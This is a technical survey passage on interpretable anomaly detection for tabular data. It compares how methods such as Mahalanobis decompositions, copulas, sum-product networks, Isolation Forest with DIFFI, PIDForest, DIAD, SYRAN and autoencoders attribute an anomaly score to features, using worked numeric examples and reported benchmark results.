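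### Dividing 90 between two thermometers

The engineer who gets the alarm wants to know which thermometer to replace. One way to divide the score uses the chain rule of probability, by which the joint density of two features is the density of the first times the density of the second given the first. Apart from a constant, *D*² is minus twice the logarithm of the joint density, so the two factors become two terms:

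*D*² = *x*₁² + (*x*₂ − *ρx*₁)² / (1 − *ρ*²).

The first reading contributes 1.5², or 2.25. Given that reading, the second should be about 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425. It is actually −1.5, which is 2.925 too low, so it contributes 2.925²/0.0975, or 87.75. This makes the second thermometer look broken, but applying the chain rule in the other order assigns 2.25 to the second thermometer and 87.75 to the first. Both divisions are exact, and the two columns give no reason to prefer either.

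Factories that monitor several related measurements often use Hotelling's *T*², a Mahalanobis distance, and tracing a high value to one measurement has been a problem in industrial quality control for decades. In *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation*, Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis (2009) review the attempts to solve it. They consider a chain-rule method the most valuable, but note that its division of *T*² among the measurements "is not unique". The division depends on the order of the measurements, and ten measurements can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

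Averaging over the orders gives each thermometer 45. This is a Shapley value, a rule from game theory that many post-hoc methods also use. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser found a short formula for a Shapley division of *D*². Feature *k* gets

(*x*ₖ − *μ*ₖ) Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ) *ω*ⱼₖ,

where the Σ with an index is an ordinary sum and *ω*ⱼₖ is an entry of the inverse covariance matrix. These terms come up anyway when one calculates the distance, so the explanation is native and costs almost nothing. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) applies the same division to records that consist of whole curves.

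The formula requires a second choice, which is how to treat an absent feature. The chain rule leaves the feature out, so the first reading alone scores 2.25. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser set the absent feature to its mean, which gives the record (1.5, 0) and a score of 23.08. They state that the two approaches give the same distance, which is true only if the features are uncorrelated.

For the record (1.5, −1.5), both approaches give each thermometer 45 because the record is symmetric. They give different results for (1.5, 0). Mayrhofer and Filzmoser's formula gives all 23.08 to the first thermometer, because the second reading is exactly average. Averaging the chain rule over both orders gives 12.66 to the first and 10.41 to the second. The chain-rule division seems better here, since a second thermometer stuck at its average value would produce this record.

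A third thermometer would break the tie. Suppose all three pairs of thermometers have the same correlation, and the third reads 1.5 when the other two read 1.5 and −1.5. For each reading, take the squared difference from the value predicted from the other two, and divide it by the variance that remains after that prediction. The result is 118 for the cold reading and 30 for each of the hot ones.

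### Bayesian networks and the direction of arrows

A *Bayesian network* shows the chosen order in a graph, where arrows lead to each feature from its "parents". The model gives the probability of each feature's value given its parents' values. The joint probability is the product of these, so its negative logarithm is a sum with one term per feature. With an arrow from the first thermometer to the second, the terms are 2.25 and 87.75 (leaving out constants), and reversing the arrow swaps the two values.

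*Markov Blanket Discovery using Minimum Message Length* (2021) calls two such graphs "Markov equivalent" if they imply the same conditional independencies. The two thermometer graphs are equivalent because neither implies any, and for normal data they fit equally well however many readings the engineers collect. Knowledge from outside the data can sometimes determine the direction of the arrow. Rain raises the water level in a sewer and the level doesn't affect the rain, so it makes sense to ask whether the level is unusual given the rain. But neither thermometer affects the other, so causal knowledge gives no reason to prefer either arrow.

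A network can also help find a broken sensor without relying on the arrows' directions. Each sensor has a *Markov blanket*, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that once these are known, the rest of the network adds no information about the sensor. One can therefore check each reading against a prediction from its blanket. *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (2013) points out that a failed check does not show that the sensor itself is broken, since the fault may be in one of the sensors used for the prediction.

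The pattern of failed checks is more informative. If sensor A is in B's blanket, B is also in A's, so a broken sensor can upset only the checks in its neighbourhood, which consists of the sensor itself and its blanket. The engineer can therefore look for the sensor whose neighbourhood matches the failures, but can't tell two sensors apart this way if they have the same neighbourhood. The two thermometers have this problem because each is the other's entire blanket, so both checks fail whichever one is broken.

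*Introduction to Graphical Modelling* (2010) says that Markov blankets help people understand data if the network has few edges for its number of nodes. An engineer who can check a reading against three neighbouring sensors would struggle to check it against forty.

### Copulas and explanations that name pairs

A detector could also show the engineer that the two readings disagree, without identifying which is wrong. A copula model gives this kind of explanation if it keeps the copula that COPOD's derivation drops. The joint density is then the product of the single-feature densities and a copula density, which measures how well the values fit together.

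The simplest version is the *Gaussian copula*. It converts each value to its percentile and then to the matching value of a standard normal variable, and describes the dependence with correlations between the converted values. *Localized Anomaly Detection via Differentiable D-vine Copulas* (Pearson, Zanello and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for its density. Applied to the thermometers, the formula divides the total of 90 into 2.25 for each reading and 85.5 for the pair. For the record with two hot readings, the pair's term is negative, at −2.19, because agreement makes a record less unusual.

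Mayrhofer and Filzmoser's method has a version for pairs too, and its result is similar.

| Way of dividing 90 | First reading | Second reading | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain rule, first reading first | 2.25 | 87.75 | |
| Chain rule, second reading first | 87.75 | 2.25 | |
| Average over both orders | 45 | 45 | |
| Gaussian copula | 2.25 | 2.25 | 85.5 |
| Shapley division with pairs | 1.15 | 1.15 | 87.69 |

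The last two rows are easier to act on because they show that the readings are unusual only in combination. Someone who saw only "45 and 45" might think both thermometers had failed.

A Gaussian copula describes every relationship by a correlation, which is too simple for many pairs of features. For example, two river levels might be nearly unrelated in dry weather but rise together in floods. *Vine copulas* build the joint distribution out of many two-feature copulas, each with its own shape. Pearson and colleagues use a D-vine, which puts the features in a row. It models each pair of neighbours, then each pair two places apart given the feature between them, and so on until it has covered every pair. Five features need 10 pair-copulas, and 100 need 4,950. The order of the row is again a choice, and Pearson and colleagues put strongly related features next to each other.

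The anomaly score is the average of the few highest pair terms, after rescaling each term by its usual spread on ordinary records. The test used hourly water levels from four sensors in an Italian sewer network. Sensor 4 had stopped following the others, although its readings stayed within the normal range. Three pair terms were high, and two of them belonged to the neighbouring pairs that included Sensor 4. An engineer could find the faulty sensor by noticing that both pairs included it.

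The third high term is more confusing. It compares the two sensors at the ends of the row, given the two in the middle. Both end sensors are healthy, and the term is high only because sensor 4, one of the middle two, is faulty and distorts the comparison. Such terms become more common as the vine grows.

Pearson and colleagues needed labelled anomalies to calibrate the method's decisions, and in their main tests they also used some to fit the vine. In those tests, the method gave the single correct label to 273 of the 335 anomalous hours in the test data, gave 32 the wrong label and left 30 undecided. When they fitted the vine on ordinary records only, the method labelled 245 correctly and left 67 undecided. They don't compare these results with another detector's.

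Their score also has the opposite weakness to COPOD's, because it uses only the pair terms. If both thermometers read 4, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 16.4, well above the cutoff. But the pair's term is −15.6 because the readings agree perfectly, so this extremely hot pipe would score as more normal than an average one. To catch both kinds of anomaly, a detector has to keep the single-feature terms as well.

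Horváth, Kovács and colleagues (2019), in *Copula-based anomaly scoring and localization for large-scale, high-dimensional continuous data*, made the model smaller by keeping only some of the pairs. They had 1.5 million hourly records from a mobile phone network, each with 54 performance counters. A full vine would need 1,431 pair-copulas. They used a tree of 53 pairs, chosen to keep as much information as possible about how the counters vary together, and assumed that the tree accounts for all other dependence.

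The explanation is a drawing of the tree in which unusual pairs are red. In one case, users' download speeds were far too low for the good signal quality. Together with other red links, this pointed to badly chosen connection settings in the cell rather than a radio problem. Neither counter alone would have shown this. But Horváth and colleagues say that reading such trees takes "deep domain specific knowledge". The individual links are also complex. For 25 of the 53 pairs, no standard copula fitted best, so the researchers used a smoothed surface with 900 parameters.

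They compared each method's anomaly scores with the true density on artificial data from a known distribution. Rare records should score high, so a more negative rank correlation is better. It was −0.63 for their method, −0.53 for Isolation Forest and −0.38 for an autoencoder. They caution that this doesn't make their method better in general, since it cannot handle categorical features, for instance.

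### Mixtures and probabilistic circuits

A *Gaussian mixture* describes the data as several normally distributed clusters, each with its own mean and covariance matrix. The density is a weighted sum of the cluster densities, and a record with a low density is anomalous. Horváth and colleagues chose not to model the joint distribution with a mixture because normal densities fall off too quickly to describe the tails well, and most anomalies are in the tails.

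Explaining an anomaly is also difficult because the logarithm of a sum doesn't separate into one term per feature. One can divide the distance to a single cluster among the features, but must first choose the cluster. Suppose a restaurant has cheap lunches and expensive dinners, and the two clusters are centred at (0, 0) and (4, 4) in hour and amount, each with a standard deviation of 1 in both features and no correlation between them. An expensive payment at lunchtime is at (0, 4), a squared distance of 16 from both centres. It could be a lunch that was far too expensive or a dinner that was far too early, and if the clusters are equally common, the model gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

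*Probabilistic circuits* combine mixtures with independence between groups of features. Lüdtke, Bartelt and Stuckenschmidt (2022), in *Outlier Explanation via Sum-Product Networks*, use sum-product networks, a type of circuit that a simple procedure can build from data. If the procedure finds groups of features that are independent of each other, it models each group separately and multiplies the results. Otherwise, it splits the rows into clusters, models each cluster separately and takes a weighted sum. It repeats this until only simple distributions of single features are left.

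This structure gives the exact density of any subset of features in one evaluation of the circuit, with the factors for the unwanted features set to 1. An explanation can then be the subset of features in which the record is most unusual. Lüdtke and colleagues start with all the features and remove one at a time, each time keeping the subset in which the record has the lowest density. They then choose a size by looking for a sharp drop in log density as features are added. With an exact model of the thermometers, the log density is −2.0 for either reading alone and −45.7 for both, a far larger drop than the 2.7 they require. The explanation would therefore be the pair, without dividing the 90 between the two readings.

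They tested the backward search on 21 artificial datasets in which each outlier is unusual only in a particular combination of two to five features. Its average F1 score, which is 1 if the explanation names exactly the right features, was 0.68, against 0.41 for ATON, a neural network built to explain outliers. With 100 features, the scores were 0.61 and 0.15. But with ten features, a method called COIN scored 0.93, higher than both.

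On nine real datasets, one of the two circuit searches that Lüdtke and colleagues tried came first in 17 of 27 comparisons. This evidence is weaker because the "correct" features were whichever ones gave an outlier its highest score under Isolation Forest, COPOD or HBOS, and the last two ignore dependence between features. The columns were also principal components, which are mixtures of the original features. Lüdtke and colleagues used circuits only to explain outliers and did not test how well circuits detect them.

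A list of two or three features is easy to read, and if there are only two, an analyst can plot them. Each part of the circuit that produced the list is a simple sum, product or bell curve, but following a density through all the nested clusters would take far longer than counting records in a sorted column.

### uLEAD-TabPFN

All these models need assumptions about the shape of the dependence. *uLEAD-TabPFN* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead models the dependence with TabPFN, a large neural network that others had pretrained on synthetic tables. Given some example rows, TabPFN predicts a missing column without further training. The detector uses one-class training.

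1. Choose up to 500 normal records as examples for TabPFN.
2. Turn each record into a new set of values *z*₁, …, *z*ₚ, each a weighted sum of the original features. Training chooses the weights of this linear encoder so that normal records' values are easy to predict from one another.
3. For each *z*ⱼ, let TabPFN predict its value *μ*ⱼ from all the others.
4. Let a small neural network estimate the usual variance *σ*ⱼ² around that prediction.
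5. The anomaly score is the average of (*z*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ)²/*σ*ⱼ².

Predicting each value from all the others avoids having to choose an order. Without the encoder, and with exact predictions, both thermometers would get 87.75, since each reading is equally far from the value predicted from the other. The terms no longer add up to 90, and the same disagreement counts twice.

On the 57 datasets of ADBench, uLEAD-TabPFN's average AUROC was 0.808, third among the methods compared and just behind a nearest-neighbour detector at 0.809. It came first on the 15 datasets with more than 100 features (0.740, against 0.719 for the next best) but seventh on the 24 with at most 20 (0.855, against 0.901 for the best). Its strength is that it succeeds on different datasets from the other detectors, most clearly on Wilt, where the task is to find diseased trees from five measurements of satellite images. It reached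 an AUROC of 0.975 there, while the others scored between 0.32 and 0.75. Pearson and colleagues found that the diseased trees in Wilt overlap almost completely with the rest in plots of the original values but show a different pattern of dependence.

Lu and colleagues describe the detector as interpretable by design. Each *z*ⱼ has its own term in the score, and because the encoder is linear, they say, its weights show how *z*ⱼ depends on the original features. But the same features also affect the prediction *μ*ⱼ, through TabPFN, and the variance, through another network, and the encoder's weights don't show these effects. In the thermometer example, the second reading departs from its prediction by *x*₂ − 0.95*x*₁. Someone who looked only at where *x*₂ enters would attribute the whole departure to the second thermometer, although a different first reading would also remove it. The coefficient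 0.95 makes the first reading's effect visible in this example, but TabPFN's prediction has no such coefficient.

The worked example from Wilt shows how little an analyst can learn from the result. The highest-ranked record has a score of 75.4, but the published attributions for its five features add up to only 24.2, so they are not shares of the score. They are also nearly even, ranging from 15% of their total to 26% for near-infrared brightness, where an equal division would give each feature 20%. The near-infrared value is at the 53rd percentile of its column. A dependence anomaly can include such a mid-range value, but the analyst can't tell from the attribution which other values it conflicts with.

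The detector would be much easier to read if it predicted the original features instead of weighted sums and used a decision tree instead of TabPFN. Lu and colleagues tested each change. Removing the encoder, so that the detector predicts the original features, lowered the average AUROC from 0.832 to 0.720 on the 42 datasets with at most 100 features. Using a decision tree lowered it from 0.808 to 0.769 over all 57 datasets. On Wilt, the AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.47 without the encoder, slightly worse than guessing, and to 0.64 with the tree.

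An unreadable predictor would matter less if it predicted the original features. An engineer can understand "the second thermometer should read between 0.8 and 2.0, and it reads −1.5" without knowing how the range was produced, and can check it by looking up past records in which the first thermometer read about 1.5. uLEAD-TabPFN predicts weighted sums of the features instead, so the engineer would have to calculate those sums for every past record and then look for records that match in all but one of them.

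## Trees, additive models and rules as detectors

A detector can use cuts such as "amount above 500 euros", or curves and equations that a person can read directly, instead of estimating probabilities. Whether a person can check the whole detector depends mostly on how many of these parts it has.

### Isolation Forest

Most detectors model normal records and flag whatever doesn't fit. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) proposed separating out the anomalies directly. Separating an unusual record from all the others usually takes far fewer random cuts of the data than separating one with many close neighbours. *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2020) describes the procedure.

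1. Draw a random sample of records, typically 256.
2. Pick a random feature and a random threshold within its range. Send the records below the threshold to the left and the rest to the right.
3. Repeat this on each side until every record is alone or the tree is eight levels deep.
4. Build 100 such trees, each from a new sample.
5. Run a record through all the trees and average the number of cuts it passes. Call this average *h*.

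The anomaly score is 2^(−*h*/*c*), where *h* is the average number of cuts it takes to isolate the record and *c* is the average expected in a random tree, about 10.2 for a sample of 256. A record that takes 10.2 cuts on average scores 0.5, and one that takes only 4 scores 0.76. If a tree stops before a record is alone, the usual implementations add an estimate of the missing cuts to the count.

In the earlier example of five payments of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 90 euros, a random threshold between 10 and 90 lands above 20 seven times out of eight, which isolates the largest payment immediately. Otherwise the second cut isolates it, so isolating the largest payment takes 1.125 cuts on average. Separating a payment of 20 from everything except the other 20 always takes two cuts.

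A person can easily read one cut, but not the whole forest. A tree with eight levels can have 255 cuts, so 100 trees can have 25,500, and a single record passes through up to 800 of them. Reading all 800 would explain little, because a cut is at 412 kilometres only because a random number generator produced 412. Carletti and colleagues attribute the forest's lack of interpretability to this randomness. A person could check one tree, but its score depends largely on chance, which is why the method needs many trees.

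### DIFFI and ExIFFI

Carletti and colleagues' method, DIFFI, works out from the trees which features isolated a record. Its version for single records, Local-DIFFI, gives every cut on the record's path through a tree the same credit,

1/*h*ₜ − 1/*h*ₘₐₓ,

where *h*ₜ is the number of cuts on that path and *h*ₘₐₓ is the depth limit. A path that reaches the limit earns nothing. A feature's importance is its average credit over all the cuts that used it, so a feature doesn't gain from being picked more often.

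Suppose three trees with a limit of eight isolate a payment as follows.

| Cuts on the path | Credit per cut |
|---|---|
| Amount | 0.875 |
| Hour, amount | 0.375 |
| Hour, distance, hour, distance | 0.125 |

The average credit is 0.625 for the amount, 0.208 for the hour and 0.125 for the distance. In the second tree, the hour gets as much credit as the amount, even if the cut on the hour did almost nothing. Only averaging over many trees corrects this. The three values also don't add up to the score, which would be 0.85 here.

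A second version, for the forest as a whole, also weights each cut by how unevenly it divides the records. The weight is highest when a cut separates a single record from the rest, and zero when it sends every record to the same side. DIFFI then divides each feature's importance for the records the forest flagged by its importance for the others.

Cutting one feature at a time leaves artificial patterns in the scores, so Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, use randomly sloped cuts that combine features. For example, a cut might separate payments for which 0.8 × amount + 0.6 × distance is below 1.3, with both features standardised. *Function Based Isolation Forest (FuBIF)* (2025) describes a later variant, EIF+, which draws the threshold from a normal distribution. When every cut combines 30 features, even a single cut is hard to interpret.

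ExIFFI is an attribution method for these sloped cuts. According to *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (2025), it credits each feature by its weight in the cut, here 0.8 and 0.6. Uneven cuts count more, especially if the record falls on the smaller side. The same paper notes that neither DIFFI nor ExIFFI gives ranges of values, so an analyst may learn that the amount mattered but not which amounts are normal.

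Both methods are better described as post-hoc than native, even though they use the forest's own cuts. The forest doesn't compute these attributions when it scores a record, and the methods' designers had to choose the formula for assigning credit. Carletti and colleagues themselves call DIFFI post-hoc. They preferred to keep the forest because they expected an interpretable detector to be less accurate, a trade-off that Rudin calls a myth.

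DIFFI uses the trees directly, so unlike SHAP it doesn't need altered records, which may be unlike anything in the real data. It is also faster. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2021) describes it as orders of magnitude faster. In Carletti and colleagues' own two tests, Local-DIFFI was about ten times as fast as SHAP in one and about six times as fast in the other.

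One of those tests used glass samples, with headlamp glass as the anomaly. Carletti and colleagues expected barium and aluminium to matter most, and Local-DIFFI usually ranked them as the top two. SHAP ranked barium first and magnesium second, which they count against it. But most headlamp samples contain no magnesium, while window glass usually contains some, so SHAP's ranking is defensible.

### PIDForest

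Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder (2019), in *PIDForest*, object that Isolation Forest defines an anomaly only as whatever the algorithm outputs. They think interpretability has to start with a definition, and they define an anomaly as a point that can be identified with a short description. By this definition, a white elephant is more anomalous than a white rabbit, because "white elephant" narrows all the animals on Earth to about fifty, while "white rabbit" leaves tens of millions.

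For numeric data, a description is a box that gives a range for one or more features. The box's *sparsity* is the share of the feature space it covers divided by the number of records in it. A record's score is the highest sparsity of any box that contains it.

Suppose the two thermometers from the previous section have produced 1,000 records, with readings between −3 and 3. The record with a hot first reading (1.5) and a cold second one (−1.5) is the only one in the box where the first reading is above 1 and the second is below −1. This box covers a third of each range, or a ninth of the space, so it is 111 times as sparse as the space as a whole. The box is the explanation, and an engineer can check it by filtering the table. It shows that the combination is rare without assigning each thermometer a share of the anomaly.

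Gopalan and colleagues know of no practical way to search all possible boxes, so PIDForest approximates the search with trees. At each step, it chooses the cut that makes the sparsity of the resulting boxes vary most. Suppose a cut halves a feature's range and leaves 99% of the records on one side. Relative to the uncut box, the crowded half has a sparsity of about 0.5 and the other half has a sparsity of about 50. If the records were spread evenly, both halves would have a sparsity of 1 and the cut would be useless. PIDForest therefore tends to ignore columns of evenly spread noise. Isolation Forest picks columns at random, so it cuts noise columns as often as any others, and it isolates a white elephant quickly only if it happens to pick both colour and species.

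Gopalan and colleagues added 50 noise columns to two six-feature datasets, one of mammogram measurements and one of thyroid data. On the mammogram data, PIDForest's AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.829 and Isolation Forest's from 0.862 to 0.722. On the thyroid data, both scores fell by more than 0.12. Without added noise, PIDForest was best or joint best on six of twelve datasets, and Isolation Forest on three.

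PIDForest used 50 trees in these tests, each up to ten levels deep, which is too much for anyone to read. But a record's score is the 75th percentile of its sparsities across the trees, so it comes from one or two boxes, and an analyst can check those without reading the rest. A box with three conditions is easy to understand, while one with ten is still easy to check with a filter but is no longer the short description that PIDForest is meant to give.

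### DIAD

Chang, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient and Interpretable Tabular Anomaly Detection*, classify PIDForest as not interpretable. Their own detector, DIAD, uses the same idea of sparsity in a model whose every part can be plotted. The model is a *generalized additive model with pairwise terms*, the same kind as the explainable boosting machine:

score = *f*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ).

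Here *f*₀ is a constant, each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each *f*ⱼₖ is a surface for a pair of features. No term uses three or more features.

DIAD learns the curves and surfaces with 900 small trees, each restricted to at most two features.

1. Scatter random points evenly over the feature space and count how many land in each leaf of a tree. Their share estimates the leaf's volume.
2. Count the share of real records in the same leaf.
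3. Divide the first share by the second to get the leaf's sparsity, and rescale it to keep the numbers small.
4. Adjust the features and thresholds by gradient descent, so that sparsity varies as much as possible between leaves.
5. To score a record, add up the values of the leaves it lands in.

All the trees that use only the amount combine into one curve, and those that use both amount and hour combine into one surface. The analyst can read these plots instead of the trees. The plots are a native explanation because they show exactly what the detector adds up.

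Chang and colleagues illustrate sparsity with blood pressure. If readings range from 0 to 400 and 0.1% of patients are above 300, that region covers a quarter of the volume, so its sparsity is 0.25/0.001, or 250. Unlike a tail probability, sparsity depends on the highest and lowest readings. One reading mistyped as 4,000 would raise it to about 925, although patients above 300 are no rarer.

They compared DIAD with ten other detectors, all at default settings and without labels. The table shows AUROC for four of the 18 datasets they report, and the average over all 18.

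| Dataset | DIAD | PIDForest | Isolation Forest | COPOD | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 0.783 | 0.740 | 0.749 | 0.496 | 0.975 |
| Thyroid | 0.761 | 0.882 | 0.814 | 0.776 | 0.751 |
| Backdoor | 0.911 | 0.742 | 0.748 | 0.789 | 0.668 |
| Donors | 0.877 | 0.611 | 0.783 | 0.815 | 0.612 |
| Average of 18 | 0.825 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.706 |

DIAD has the best average, so on these datasets the readable model wasn't less accurate than Isolation Forest. Its lead is small, however, and comes mainly from large datasets such as Backdoor (95,000 records) and Donors (619,000). (The published results for LOF are upside down. Its 0.057 on Vowels is exactly one minus the 0.943 that Gopalan and colleagues found.)

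DIAD does far worse than nearest neighbours on Vowels, a dataset of speech measurements. Gopalan and colleagues suggest that individual columns may not be the right units for describing anomalies in sound and images, and that distances between whole records can work better. This may explain the result, since DIAD can only split on one or two columns at a time.

Chang and colleagues repeated the test with 50 noise columns on the thyroid and mammography data. They reported losses of 2 to 3% for DIAD and for a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data, and 7 to 17% for the other methods, but DIAD's average loss in their table is 3.5 points. COPOD lost the most, 17.6 points, because each noise column adds its own tail term to the total. The support vector machine lost only 2.7 points, but on the thyroid data it was close to guessing even before the noise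 was added. PIDForest lost 7.5 points and still beat DIAD on the noisy thyroid data, 0.760 to 0.711.

The noise in this test was evenly spread, and DIAD's training ignores noise of that kind. Most measurement noise is closer to a bell curve, whose tails are sparse, so DIAD might well cut there and do worse.

### Reading DIAD's plots

The mammography dataset has about 11,000 records, each with six measurements of a bright spot on an X-ray that may be a sign of breast cancer. For the record that DIAD scored highest, Chang and colleagues show the four terms that contributed most. Three are curves, each with a line marking the record's value, and they show that its contrast, noise and area are unusually high. The fourth is a surface for area and grey level. The record has middling values of both, a combination few other records have. (The area is presumably larger than most but about halfway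 along its range, since Chang and colleagues call it both "large" and "middle".) The surface contributes only 0.05 to the score, but a sum of single-feature terms could not have shown that the combination is rare.

Chang and colleagues didn't ask radiologists whether these were the right reasons, and leave user studies to future work. The plots did show where DIAD was wrong on other datasets. On the thyroid data, it gave high scores to high values of three blood measurements because few patients have them. After further training with labelled cases, the curves reversed, because low values were the sign of disease. The Donors data consists of school funding proposals, and the "anomalies" are the outstanding ones. DIAD at first scored a proposal higher if it was *not* fully funded, though full funding is a known sign of an outstanding proposal.

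Both original explanations accurately described how the detector scored the data, but the scoring was wrong. Someone with medical knowledge could have spotted the thyroid error in the curves without labels, and Chang and colleagues suggest editing such curves by hand.

The time it takes to read all the plots depends on the number of features. With six features, there are at most 6 curves and 15 surfaces, which a careful person can read in an afternoon. With thirty, there are up to 465 plots, and nobody will check them all. A reader can still look at the largest terms for a single alarm, but hundreds of small terms may make up much of the score. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that data with many features needs sparser explanations.

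### Decision-tree autoencoders

An autoencoder usually uses a neural network to reconstruct each record. *An explainable autoencoder integrating regression and classification trees for anomaly detection* presents EOTE, which uses decision trees instead. EOTE predicts categories with classification trees and numbers with regression trees, so it can handle tables that contain both.

In the simplest design of this kind, each column has its own tree, which predicts that column's value from the other columns. A bank's tree for the type of shop might contain the rule "if the amount is below 30 euros and the hour is between 12 and 2, the shop is a restaurant", which holds for 95% of the past payments that meet both conditions. A payment of 20 euros to a jeweller at one o'clock breaks the rule. The analyst can read the rule, filter past payments by the same conditions and count the exceptions.

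uLEAD-TabPFN cannot give explanations like this. But the trees don't solve the problem of the two thermometers, since their errors don't show which of two conflicting columns is wrong.

*An explainable autoencoder integrating regression and classification trees for anomaly detection* (2026) reports that its detector, EOTE, was among the best of 13 on 110 datasets. But replacing TabPFN with a decision tree made Lu and colleagues' detector less accurate.

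A tree with five levels has up to 32 rules, so 30 columns with one tree each can have up to 960 rules, which is too many to review. But an alarm about one column involves a single rule with at most five conditions. In a tree with fifteen levels, a rule can have fifteen conditions and may apply to only a few past records, which makes it hard to judge whether the rule reflects a real pattern.

### SYRAN's equations

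A tree's rules can only approximate a smooth relationship as a series of steps. *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (Hossain, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) presents SYRAN, a detector that searches for equations instead. It uses one-class training to find formulas that give approximately 1 for every normal record. A record is anomalous if the formulas give values far from 1.

They tested the idea on the orbits of 13 planets and dwarf planets. By Kepler's third law, the square of the orbital period *T* is proportional to the cube of the orbit's size *a*. If we measure both relative to the Earth's, *T*²/*a*³ is 1 for everything that orbits the Sun. About 30% of the formulas SYRAN found were versions of this law. Jupiter has *a* = 5.20 and *T* = 11.86, which gives 1.00. If someone entered its period as 8 years, the result would be 0.46. Neither value would be unusual on its own, but the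 equation would show that they don't match.

To find an equation, SYRAN generates random formulas, then repeatedly changes and recombines the better ones. It looks for the formula *f* with the lowest value of

*L* = *L*₁ + max(0, Δ − *L*ₙₒᵢₛₑ) + *γ* log(1 + log(1 + *c*)).

*L*₁ is the average distance of *f* from 1 on normal records. Minimising *L*₁ alone would favour useless formulas such as sin²*x* + cos²*x*, which equals 1 for any record. The second term prevents this by requiring *f* to differ from 1 by at least Δ on average on random records. The third term penalises the formula's complexity *c*, with a strength *γ* set by the user.

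SYRAN normally learns 50 equations, each from two randomly chosen features. It divides a record's deviation from each equation by the average deviation of normal records, maps the result to a value between 0.5 and 1, and averages the 50 values, which limits how much one equation can change the score. A record with average deviations from every equation scores 0.731. However far it deviates from one equation, its score rises only to about 0.736, whereas deviations of 1.5 times the average from all 50 would raise it to 0.818. A violation as clear as the one in the Jupiter example could therefore fail to raise an alarm. Fifty equations also leave most pairs uncovered when there are many features. With 30 features, at least 385 of the 435 pairs have no equation.

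On 19 datasets with at most 30 features, SYRAN ranked slightly below LOF and some other detectors, but the differences were not statistically significant. The best single equation for each dataset did better on average than any of the 14 rival methods, but Hossain and colleagues selected it by its AUROC on the test data, which requires labels. They suggest that an expert could choose a good equation by reading all 50, but they did not test this.

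Some of the equations are simple enough for this. The best one for a dataset of Italian wines is 1.0759/(alcohol − 11.1282), which equals 1 at an alcohol content of 12.2%. It separated the normal wines from the others perfectly, and Hossain and colleagues conclude that the dataset may be too easy to be a useful test. On Wolberg's breast cancer data, the best equation had an AUROC of 0.977. It was *x* + |1 − *x*|, where *x* is the rating for uniformity of cell size. Since ratings start at 1, this simplifies to 2*x* − 1, which equals 1 only for the lowest rating.

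A person could read 50 equations of this length in an hour. But with a much weaker penalty on complexity, the best equation for the same data became

(1.05/*x*₃)^(−0.0526 × 2.2257 × *x*₆).

This raised the AUROC to 0.992. The formula uses only two ratings, cell shape and bare nuclei, and anyone can calculate it by hand, but a pathologist would struggle to explain why one rating should be raised to the power of the other.

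## Neural detectors that score each feature: autoencoders and TCCM

Some neural detectors compute one number per feature on the way to the anomaly score. These numbers look like a native explanation, even though nobody can follow a record through the network's thousands of weights. The best-known detector of this kind is the autoencoder. A newer one is TCCM, from 2025, whose designers present its explanations as one of its main advantages.

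### How an autoencoder scores a record

An autoencoder learns to copy its input through a bottleneck.

1. An *encoder* compresses the record's features into a shorter list of numbers, the code.
2. A *decoder* expands the code into a full record again, the reconstruction.
3. Training adjusts both parts to bring the reconstructions of the training records as close as possible to the originals.
4. For a new record, the difference between the original and its reconstruction is the anomaly score.

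Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, give the usual formula. For a record with *n* features, where *x*ⱼ is a value and *x̂*ⱼ its reconstruction,

score = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)².

The code is too short to hold every value separately, so the network has to use regularities in the training data. If customers spend more when they are further from home, one number in the code can represent both amount and distance. That number can't accurately represent both values for a payment that breaks this pattern, so the network reconstructs the payment poorly.

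The score is the exact sum of one term per feature. Each term is easy to read because it compares a value with its reconstruction, such as an amount of 900 euros with a reconstructed amount of 40. But the largest terms may belong to features with nothing wrong with them.

### Smearing

Suppose a pump has sensors for motor current, oil temperature and vibration. All three readings rise and fall with the pump's load, and the current changes three times as much as each of the other two. We express each reading as a difference from its average.

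The simplest autoencoder for this pump is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds, and its code is a single number. All its reconstructions lie on one line through the average, in the direction (0.9, 0.3, 0.3), or (0.905, 0.302, 0.302) when scaled to length 1.

Now the current sensor breaks and reads 3 while the pump runs at its average load, so the record is (3, 0, 0). The encoder multiplies each reading by the matching entry of the direction and adds the results, which gives a code of 0.905 × 3, or 2.71. The decoder multiplies the direction by this code.

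| | Current | Temperature | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | 2.45 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Squared error | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Share of the total | 18% | 41% | 41% |

The broken sensor gets 18% of the blame and each healthy sensor gets 41%. The code can represent only the load, so a high current is encoded as a fairly high load. From that load, the decoder produces a fairly high current, which hides most of the fault, and a temperature and vibration above their real values. This spread of error from an abnormal feature to normal ones is called *smearing*.

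If feature *j* is the only faulty one, its share of the error is 1 − *u*ⱼ², where *u*ⱼ is its entry in the unit-length direction. This share doesn't depend on the size of the fault, so a reading of 300 would produce the same three percentages. The feature with the most influence on the code gets the smallest share of the error from its own faults.

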